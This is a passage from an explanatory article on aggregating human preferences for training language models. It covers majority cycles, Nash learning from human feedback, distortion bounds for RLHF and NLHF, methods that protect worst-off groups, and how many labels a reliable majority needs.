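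The theorem uses the Luce model of rankings, in which each answer has a weight. Each person independently draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, a person ranks A first half the time. All weights must lie between two fixed limits, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

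Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows because there are more chances for one to occur. With equal weights and three raters, any particular three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18, or about 5.6%. If $n$ answers are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent under this model, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. That is about 15% for 99 answers and 0.3% for 300.

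More raters usually make a cycle less likely. In the whole population, the share who prefer A to B is $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, where $\lambda$ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\ln\lambda$ as the score, so a reward model could represent this population's pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. With weights 3, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 3.3% of the time, and 101 raters do so less than 0.1% of the time. If the weights are exactly equal, the chance of a cycle rises with the number of raters, but only from 5.6% with three raters to a limit of about 8.8%, and the population is evenly split on every pair.

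The theorem gives little reason to expect a cycle when millions of users choose among a handful of answers. Cycles are likely when five raters judge hundreds of answers, but they are weak evidence about what most users prefer.

Liu and colleagues reply that in practice there are few raters and endless possible answers. That is true, but many of those answers are paraphrases, and a cycle among paraphrases hardly matters. The Luce model also ignores how a person's tastes are related. Under it, a person's choice between two answers doesn't help predict their choice between two others, whereas real users who like one short answer probably like other short answers. Cycles also require people to differ in more than one way. If everyone ranked answers by how close they came to their own ideal length, the answer closest to the median person's ideal would beat every other, by a result of the economist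 Duncan Black.

Liu and colleagues also estimate that three answers would form a cycle about 6% of the time if every possible division of the population among the six rankings were equally likely. They consider this far from negligible. But nothing suggests that real opinions are distributed this way, so the frequency of cycles among real users has to be measured.

### How often cycles occur

The closest measurement concerns images. For Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, two panels of five professional designers compared four AI-generated designs for each prompt, using nine criteria with 80 prompts each. Depending on the criterion, the majority's choices contained a cycle on 6–15% of prompts. For overall preference, the figure was 15% in both panels. The researchers calculated the same statistic for other collections of human preferences, always with four items and five people:

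| What people ranked | Sets of four with a cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated graphic designs | 6–15% |
| Sushi | 11% |
| Films | 15% |
| AI-generated photo-style images | 6% |
| Anything, if everyone ranked at random | 21% |

These figures probably overstate how often a large population would have a cycle. The designers split 3–2 on 47% of pairs, so one designer changing sides would reverse the majority on any of those pairs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, blurred by individual differences. Some sets with a cycle may also have a clear winner, a fourth image that beats the other three.

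There seems to be no published count of this kind for written answers to the same prompt. Such a count could use rankings like those OpenAI collected to test its Model Spec, which cover four answers per prompt.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives indirect evidence about chatbots, from 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the log odds of the votes into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from random noise alone, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But its practical effect was tiny, and after allowing for noise, using a single score per model lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit.

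A cyclic part is also weaker evidence than a majority cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that preferences can have a cyclic part and still fit a single ranking, as they do in the colour example. Xing's data compare models across many prompts and people, and one model might win on coding prompts and another on poetry, so the data can't show whether three answers to one prompt form a cycle.

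Xing suggests uneven attention as another cause. Suppose that after careful thought everyone would rank answer A above B and B above C, but the difference between B and C is easy to see and the other differences are subtle. People might then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Each majority matches the careful ranking, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three percentages, and the standard loss ranks B first. Xing's analysis can't show whether this happened in Chatbot Arena.

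Cycles at the top are uncommon in elections. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) cites earlier research that found no strict Condorcet winner in 6.7% of the elections in one dataset and in fewer than 0.3% in each of the others. In the paper's own, more varied collection, 86% of elections had a strict winner, another 8% had a candidate that lost to nobody but tied with someone, and about 6% had neither. City rankings had the lowest share of strict winners, at 37%. The collection also treats Formula 1 races as elections, so not all of its "voters" are people expressing a preference.

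Among these comparisons, political elections are probably the most likely to have a strict Condorcet winner, since parties and campaigns organise opinion along familiar lines. The city rankings show that such a winner can be missing much more often in other settings. The evidence suggests that majority cycles affect a minority of prompts, most likely those where several answers are about equally popular.

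*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as the voters, and searched every set of three measures for at least one cycle. This shows that such cycles are easy to construct, but not how often they occur among people, because no person made any of the comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that the preferences of individual AI judges formed cycles at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Those are inconsistencies within one judge, whereas a majority cycle can arise even when every person's preferences are consistent.

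Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form cycles that conflict with a reward model trained on human-checked data. This makes sense when the cycles come from mistakes, but it hides any real disagreement that caused them.

### Training as a game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids the single score. It first trains a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It then treats training as a game:

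1. Two players each choose how often to give each answer.
2. Each player draws an answer at random according to those frequencies.
3. A randomly chosen person picks the better of the two, and that player wins.

Each player looks for the frequencies that do best against the strongest possible opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two players' frequencies, and $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the person picks the first player's answer. Either player can guarantee a draw on average by copying the other. The solution, called a Nash equilibrium, is therefore a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

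If there is a Condorcet winner, the solution is to give that answer every time. In the colour example, a player who always answers blue wins 60% of the time against either red or green. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a single answer can be the solution only if it is the Condorcet winner, and that the solution is then unique.

In the three-group cycle, a player who always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one who always answers C. Giving A and B equally often is better, but an opponent who always answers A still wins 58% of the time. If a player gives each answer a third of the time, any answer the opponent gives wins exactly half the time.

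The mix is unequal when the majorities differ in size, because each answer's frequency is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the population that Procaccia and colleagues used to study near-copies, a beats b with 64% of the votes, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%. The solution therefore gives a and c about 42% of the time each and b about 15%.

Voting theorists have studied this solution since the 1960s under the name "maximal lottery". Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF produces a maximal lottery if people who like two answers equally choose between them at random. Exact copies of an answer share its probability and don't change the probabilities of other answers. By contrast, in Procaccia and colleagues' example, adding a copy of c changed the winner under the standard loss.

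With a short list of answers, a computer can find the solution by linear programming. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so developers train it against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested one such method on simulated preferences. In the colour example, the model learned to answer blue almost every time, with or without green on the list. A model trained with RLHF switched from blue to red when they added green. In the cycle, the game-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time.

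In practice, NLHF also penalises both players for moving away from the reference model, which weakens these guarantees. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equally often. With a penalty weight of 0.1, NLHF gives A about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for RLHF. The results differ because A's advantage over B is 0.1 in the win probabilities that NLHF uses and 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry scores that RLHF uses.

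### Costs and results

A reward model can score 100 answers in 100 evaluations, but a preference model that takes two answers at a time needs 4,950 evaluations to compare every pair. The order of the two answers can also change the preference model's prediction.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the computation by evaluating each answer only once. Their method gives each answer a list of numbers and compares two answers by combining their lists with a simple formula. With two numbers per answer, each answer can be a point on a clock face that beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Answers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock then form a cycle, because 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12. Swapping the order of two answers exactly reverses the prediction. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model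 is a special case of the method.

The researchers tested this on cycles they built from a dataset of AI feedback, using its separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, against 50–63% for a Bradley–Terry model. No model that gives each answer a single score could have done much better, since such scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The test shows that the researchers' model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them.

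On RewardBench, the new method raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Each test question compares only two answers, so cycles can't explain the improvement. The extra numbers may have helped by making the model more flexible.

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train a chatbot and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the chatbot's answers with its own. After three rounds with the researchers' training method and the smaller preference model, the chatbot won 48% of comparisons, compared with 44% when trained with Bradley–Terry scores. But its answers were about 20% longer. When the evaluation corrected for length, it won 38%, compared with 42% for Bradley–Terry. These results don't show that abandoning the single score produces answers people like better.

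Repeated rounds of training require more computation, but a few may be enough. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a version of NLHF in which each new model trains against the previous one. The first round is against the reference model, so it rewards answers for their average result against that model's answers, much as RLHF does. Later rounds take account of which answers beat the ones that are now common. Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences nearly fit a single score, the first two rounds capture the main effect. When preferences fit a single score exactly, NLHF and RLHF have the same solution.

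Koriyama and Liang also object that NLHF is too pessimistic, because it optimizes a model against the strongest possible opponent, and users don't choose answers to defeat a model. That is a fair criticism of the game as a description of how people use chatbots. But the worst case is still informative about majority preference, because it shows whether most people would prefer some other model.

### Whether a random answer represents a majority

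When preferences form a cycle, NLHF guarantees that no rival model would win more than half of the comparisons, averaged over the answers the model might draw. But when the model draws A, two thirds of people would still have preferred C.

The random model doesn't give people their favourite answer more often on average, either, but no group always misses out. If a model always answers A, one third of people get their first choice every time and the rest never do, whereas if it answers at random, everyone gets their first choice a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a mixture is more honest because it reflects the lack of agreement instead of favouring one answer that has no better claim than the others. However, someone who asks the same question twice may get different answers, and on questions of fact, the model could give a false answer some of the time.

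Liu and colleagues see the mixture as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does this only when there is no Condorcet winner. If one answer beats every rival with 51% of the votes, the model always gives that answer. A small change in opinion can therefore change the output greatly. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, if enough people changed their minds for a to narrowly beat c, a's share would jump from 42% to 100%. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of diversity relies on the same ranking model as their theorem about cycles, with few raters and many answers.

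Choosing an answer at random is fair when no majority choice exists, but the result isn't what most people prefer. Unlike an election, a language model can also write a new candidate answer. One that combines the best parts of A, B and C, or presents all three views, might beat each of them, like the fourth answer in Liu and colleagues' example. A developer can ask raters whether it does before choosing at random.

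### Detail and consistency

A reward model might also miss a cycle because it can't tell the answers apart. Dong and colleagues study how this depends on the representation, the list of features from which a reward model calculates its score. They describe a trade-off between representing answers in detail and finding scores that fit people's combined preferences.

In one example, A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model that receives only the first feature must give A and C the same score, so it can't represent the majority preference for C over A. A reward model that receives both features can distinguish all three answers, but no set of scores can match all three majorities.

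They split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss with perfect predictions, $\bar p$ is the actual share of people who prefer one answer to another, $\tilde p$ is the average share over all pairs with the same features, and $\Delta r$ is the score gap. The first part is the extra loss from missing detail. The second, which the researchers call the agreement cost, is the extra loss from forcing preferences into one score. More detail reduces the first part and tends to increase the second.

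In the three-answer example, the best prediction is 50% for every pair and the loss is about 0.057 per comparison, with one feature or with both. The loss comes entirely from missing detail with one feature, and entirely from agreement cost with both.

The researchers measured both parts on simulated data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so the researchers conclude that a more detailed representation can make a reward model worse.

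An intermediate level of detail can do best only when data is limited, training is imperfect or the scores are restricted in some way. Without those limits, more detail can't increase the lowest possible total loss, because a reward model can always give extra features no weight and produce the same scores as before. A less detailed representation may help with those problems, but it removes a cycle only by treating different answers as the same, and people would still disagree about those answers.

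## Majority preference and average benefit

An answer that a majority of users prefers to each alternative can still leave users worse off on average. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from a new answer and the other 30% lose 3 units. Most users prefer the new answer, but the average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

An option that a majority prefers can still lower the average benefit if the minority loses enough. If the majority's share is $m$, this happens when each person in the minority loses more than $m/(1-m)$ times what each person in the majority gains. That threshold is about 1.04 times the gain for a 51% majority, 2.3 times for a 70% majority, and nine times for a 90% majority.

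The college assistant that stops mentioning the Pell Grant is probably an example of this, because the students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for averaging in 1955. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains his proof that if a society's preferences follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't say that the weights must be equal, and it doesn't explain how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which majority rule avoids having to do.

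### What choices show about strength

If people always pick the answer they prefer, their votes show the direction of each preference but not its strength. The 70/30 case produces 70 votes to 30. The votes would be the same if each person in the minority lost only 0.1, but the average user would then gain 0.67.

Choices contain some information about how strong preferences are if people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who gains 1 from the new answer then picks it 73% of the time, and someone who loses 3 picks it 5% of the time. A researcher who asked each person the same question many times could calculate the 1 and the −3 from these percentages.

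Most datasets don't allow this, because they contain few repeated judgements and often don't identify the rater. When everyone in the example chooses once, the new answer gets 52.6% of the choices. It would get the same share in a population where every user gained 0.1, even though the average user in the example loses. Anonymous single choices can't distinguish these two populations, however many are collected.

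Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this problem is general. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's utilities by, for example, 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average utility of every answer stays the same, but 99% of people now choose at random, so choices between any two answers split within half a percentage point of 50–50. With larger multipliers and correspondingly more indifferent people, all populations produce practically the same data, whichever answer has the highest average utility.

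Procaccia and colleagues prove that any RLHF algorithm's estimate can be arbitrarily far from a population's average utilities. This result requires utilities with no upper limit. The sign estimator avoids the problem only under the assumption that utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, which isn't true of the 70/30 population.

Shirali and colleagues also show how the standard loss can favour an answer that nobody likes much. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths:

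| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and count it as a fault. But two of the three types prefer medium to short, and two prefer medium to long. Medium is therefore the Condorcet winner, and ranking it first is correct by the majority's standard.

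### The least benefit a method must lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best average utility. In their model, each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and picks A over B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))\big).$$

Here β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. It is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF, which is also usually written β.

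A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model it trains, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the benefit they might have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

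even with unlimited users.

| β | Chance of picking the better answer if utilities differ by 1 | The same if they differ by 0.1 | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 2.53 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 5.00 |

More reliable raters make the bound worse because, at high β, people pick their preferred answer almost every time whether they care a lot or only moderately. Their choices therefore give less information about how strong their preferences are.

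The proof uses a population that splits evenly on every pair of answers. In an example with β = 5 and a long list of answers, about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority picks it 38% of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so a method can only guess which answer it is.

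In this population, 80% of people would rather have any other answer than the special one, so majority rule would also give up the benefit that the method loses. However, a developer who wanted to follow the majority couldn't do so from these data either, because the pooled choices show a tie even where 80% of people lean the same way.

If each user supplied several comparisons, a method could in principle detect the minority by the consistency of its choices. Even then, the bound applies to any method that gives an answer no more than an equal share of the output when that answer loses to every alternative. Both RLHF and NLHF do this.

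### Why NLHF reaches the bound

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion matches the bound exactly. Their proof starts from the fact that no other model, including the one with the highest average utility, can win more than half of its comparisons against NLHF's model.

The next step turns this win rate into a statement about utilities. As the utility difference between two answers grows from 0 to 1, the logistic curve starts with a slope of β/4 and then flattens. Its average slope over that range is σ(β) − ½. For any population, these two slopes limit how much a win rate can hide:

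$$P(A \succ B)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(A)-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(B),$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility. Let A come from NLHF's model and B from the best model. The left side is then at least zero, so the best model's average utility is at most $\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-1/2}$ times that of NLHF's model. This fraction is the lower bound in another form. The guarantee holds for any reference model, any limit on how far training may move from it, and any way of choosing which answers to compare.

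### RLHF's worst case and a reply

RLHF does worse than NLHF in this analysis. With no limit on how far the model can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice NLHF's. RLHF's distortion is never more than the square of the lower bound, or 6.4 at β = 5.

A limit on movement can make the loss grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with three answers. Here is a version with β = 5:

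| Answer | Utility to 2.5% of people | Utility to 97.5% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.975 |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (3.1% of the time, versus 3.0% for a) because a few users strongly favor it. The reward model therefore scores b above a.

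This would do no harm if the trained model could give c, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference model hardly ever gives c, and gives a and b equally often. The limit then lets the model switch between a and b but not make c common, so RLHF trains it to give b almost every time. Users get about an eighth of the benefit they would get from a. In a similar example with β = 10 and a minority of 0.02%, RLHF reduces the benefit by a factor of about 500.

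Because 97.5% of people prefer a to b, the trained model fails the majority as well as the average user.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the reference model gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The new analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before training the language model. In a representative case, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference model.

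If there is no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This result, from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assumes that both answers in each comparison come independently from the reference model, that β is at least 1, and that the reward model has unlimited data. It concerns how fast the loss grows with β, so it doesn't show that RLHF equals NLHF at any particular β.

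Developers do better to collect comparisons between answers that the reference model actually gives. Reusing a public dataset, or comparisons of an older model's answers, can create a mismatch. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. $B$ is a logarithm, so a thousandfold mismatch makes it only about 7. But small differences multiply over long texts. If one model makes each of 200 words 10% likelier than another does, the whole text is about 190 million times as likely, and $B$ is at least 19.

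### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A distortion bound describes how a method performs on the population where it does worst. It doesn't show how often such populations occur, and the method with the better worst case can still do worse with ordinary users. The proofs rely on unusual patterns, such as a tiny group with intense preferences whose votes exactly offset everyone else's.

The size of the bound also depends on two things that comparisons can't reveal: β, which depends on how far apart the best and worst answers are on the utility scale, and where zero is on that scale. In the coin-toss population, the special answer is 2.5 times as good as the others (0.20 against 0.08). If every answer were worth 1 more to everyone, the special answer would be only 1.1 times as good (1.20 against 1.08), but everyone would still make the same choices.

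Brodkey and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary cases, because they started from ratings and could measure average utility directly. One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The other used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, playing 16 personas. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, trained on those, and checked the results against ratings they had held back.

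In the main tests, simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, where the theory gives no guarantee. Even so, NLHF's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 for the coffees and 1.36 for the answers. That group got between 74% and 78% of the benefit that the best fixed mix would have given it. These losses are real but far from the theoretical worst case. The tests covered only four coffees and six answers to one factual question, so they provide little evidence about contested subjects, where minorities with strong preferences are more likely.

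### Groups that an average leaves behind

Average utility can be high even when one group does badly. In the coffee test, NLHF raised average utility for the whole population compared with serving the coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups.

The method that Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose in *MaxMin-RLHF* trains for whichever group is worst off. It has two stages:

1. Sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each. The algorithm alternates between assigning raters to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to its raters.
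2. Train the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

In an experiment with film reviews, a majority of simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Ordinary RLHF produced text that was very positive but not concise. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that training with a single reward model must leave a gap between how well the resulting model serves a group and how well a model trained for that group would serve it. Their lower bound on this gap rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks.

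Max-min training, which protects the worst-off group, can conflict with majority rule more than averaging does. In the 70/30 case, both methods reject the new answer. If only 1% of users lost out, averaging would favour the new answer, but max-min training would still reject it, provided those users were modelled as a separate group.

Shirali and colleagues object that choices can't show who is worst off. Suppose group 1 values answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, and group 2 values A at 0 and B at 3. The lowest utility is 0 with A and 1 with B, so max-min picks B. Adding 10 to both of group 2's utilities changes nobody's choices, but group 1 is now worst off either way, and max-min picks A. The answer with the higher average utility stays the same, because the added constant raises both averages equally. To use max-min, a developer must therefore decide how to compare levels of benefit between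 groups, which users' choices can't determine.

As a compromise, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. The strictest possible limit gives max-min. Their method requires estimates of each person's or group's utilities and assumes that these utilities are weighted sums of known features.

Brodkey and colleagues give different groups different answers instead of a single compromise. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), uses information a chatbot may have about a user, such as settings or custom instructions, to place the user in one or more groups. It keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes for someone who belongs to several. Each time a rater compares answers, it updates the mixes for all of that rater's groups.

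With enough data, GLHF gives every group the guarantee that NLHF gives only to the population as a whole, and it needs only one comparison per rater. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. The guarantee is stronger when a group's members want similar things. If they all share a favourite answer and the limit on movement allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

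GLHF reduced worst-group distortion from 1.28 to 1.08 for the coffees and from 1.36 to 1.07 for the answers. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so for the worst-served group, one mix trained for everybody (1.28) was worse than no training. GLHF can also reduce the conflict between majority preference and average benefit, because the majority and a minority can each get the answer they prefer. It can't do this for groups that the developer didn't define, or for users who reveal nothing about themselves.

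### Repeated questions and known raters

A developer who wants to maximise average utility needs data on how strongly people feel. One source is repetition. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how often each person must compare the same two models on the same task. If a model wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons, one of their methods estimates that person's utility difference as

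$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,$$

and averages the estimates over people. The harmonic numbers $H_k$ keep the estimate finite when someone always makes the same choice, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

In the 70/30 case with β at 1, this estimate has the wrong sign on average with seven comparisons per person. With eight or more, it correctly shows that the average user loses. A smaller gap in average utility, $\Delta$, requires more comparisons per person, but the number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. A simpler method, which caps each person's estimate at the largest possible difference, requires a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

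Existing data include far too few votes per user to measure how strong each user's preferences are. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Repeated answers must also be independent. A person who remembers choosing A an hour ago may choose it again for consistency, which would make a weak preference look strong.

Even two choices from the same person help distinguish populations in which the new answer has the same overall share. In the 70/30 population, 37% of people would pick the new answer both times, compared with 28% if everyone gained 0.1. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much utilities vary between people, then correct DPO's loss for this variation. The correction is approximate, but it only requires a record that two labels came from the same person, not names or profiles.

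If a user of every type labels every pair, a modified version of DPO can learn average utility exactly. Its loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, because under the Bradley–Terry model the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A over B depend on the sum of all the types' utility differences. For example, if one type gains 1 from choosing A over B and another loses 3, the total loss is 2, so a unanimous verdict for B is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as one for A.

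Discarding every disagreement wastes most of the data on divisive questions. If ten types each chose at random, they would all agree on about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right average must ignore the disagreements. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each type and average the scores, which takes more compute and storage.

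### Response times

The time people take to choose between two answers may reveal how strongly they prefer one, without repeated questions or any record of who chose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person choosing between answers A and B accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches either $b$, when they choose A, or $-b$, when they choose B. The total drifts towards the preferred answer at a speed $v$, the difference in utility between the answers, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. The choices alone, without the times, follow a Bradley–Terry model.

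Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice, written as +1 or −1, by a weight that is large for quick choices and near zero for slow ones. They prove that the average of these products equals, in expectation, the population's average utility difference, even if each anonymous rater chooses only once. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the same response times.

In the 70/30 case, the drift-diffusion model implies that the minority would decide about a third faster on average than the majority. A developer could then use the weights to find that the average user is worse off with the new answer, even though most users choose it. Individual decision times vary widely, so the developer would need many of them to detect this difference.

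The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary $b$, meaning that they require equally strong evidence before they choose. If cautious people take longer over everything, their preferences will look weaker than they are. Reading time also complicates the method, because comparing two long answers takes a while however strong the preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

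Their tests used simulated data and an experiment in which people chose between sums of money at different dates. The estimates that used response times came close to those of a method given $b$ in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data was used. Nobody has run the same test on chatbot answers, because standard preference datasets don't include response times. Recording them would take little effort, but raters who learned that quick choices count for more could gain influence by clicking faster.

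## Which failures more data can repair

Most developers would find it simpler to buy more of the comparisons they already use than to start recording response times. But more comparisons reduce only one of three errors that can make a reward model's predictions differ from users' preferences.

Take one pair of answers. Let $p$ be the share of users who prefer A to B, and $q$ the share of labels that would favour A if the developer kept labelling in the same way forever. Let $\hat s$ be the share that the reward model predicts, and $s_\infty$ the share it would predict after training on unlimited labels. Then

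$$\hat s - p = (\hat s - s_\infty) + (q - p) + (s_\infty - q).$$

- Sampling error, $\hat s - s_\infty$, exists because the developer has a limited number of labels. It shrinks as labels are added.
- Collection bias, $q - p$, exists because the raters differ from the users or share a mistake. It stays the same however many labels the developer buys.
- Method error, $s_\infty - q$, exists because the loss or the form of the score can't reproduce the labels' true shares. It remains with unlimited data.

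In the earlier example where 70% of raters but only 45% of users prefer A, the collection bias is 25 percentage points. If 74 of 100 labels happen to favour A, sampling error adds 4 points. There is no method error because there are only two answers. In the colour example, 60% of people prefer blue to red, but a reward model trained on unlimited data predicts 42%, a method error of −18 points.

Removing only the sampling error can make the result worse. A single label from those raters matches what most users prefer 30% of the time, but the majority vote of 65 labels almost never does.

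### How many labels a majority needs

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption about a label, which is that it represents a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If that holds, the share of $n$ labels that favour A has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the sample majority to be right 95% of the time, $p$ must lie about 1.645 standard errors from one half, so

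$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

| True split | Independent labels needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 90–10 | 3 |
| 75–25 | 9 |
| 60–40 | About 65 |
| 56–44 | About 185 |
| 51–49 | About 6,800 |

A 20% rate of random errors, which turns a 60–40 split into 56–44, therefore nearly triples the number of labels needed.

Real datasets have far fewer labels than this on contested pairs. MultiPref has four per pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of them, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". With four labels and a population split 60–40, the majority's choice wins the vote 48% of the time, the minority's wins 18%, and the rest are ties. At 65 labels per pair, a dataset as large as Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, would cover only about 3,600 pairs.

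### What generalising can replace

A reward model can pool labels from similar prompts, so it doesn't have to learn each pair separately. Suppose 1,000 prompts each offer a choice between a direct answer and a hedged one, 60% of people prefer the direct answer on each prompt, and each prompt has one label. The pooled labels estimate that 60% with a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that labelling many examples once beats labelling a few repeatedly if the raters are good enough. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller deliberately corrupted the labels on images of handwritten digits and found that repeated labelling becomes more valuable as errors become more common. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that the best choice of labels also depends on the budget.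 When good labels cost $1 and weak ones 10 cents, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024.

These results suggest collecting one label per pair where people mostly agree and several labels per pair where they disagree. But none of the three studies measured what most chatbot users prefer.

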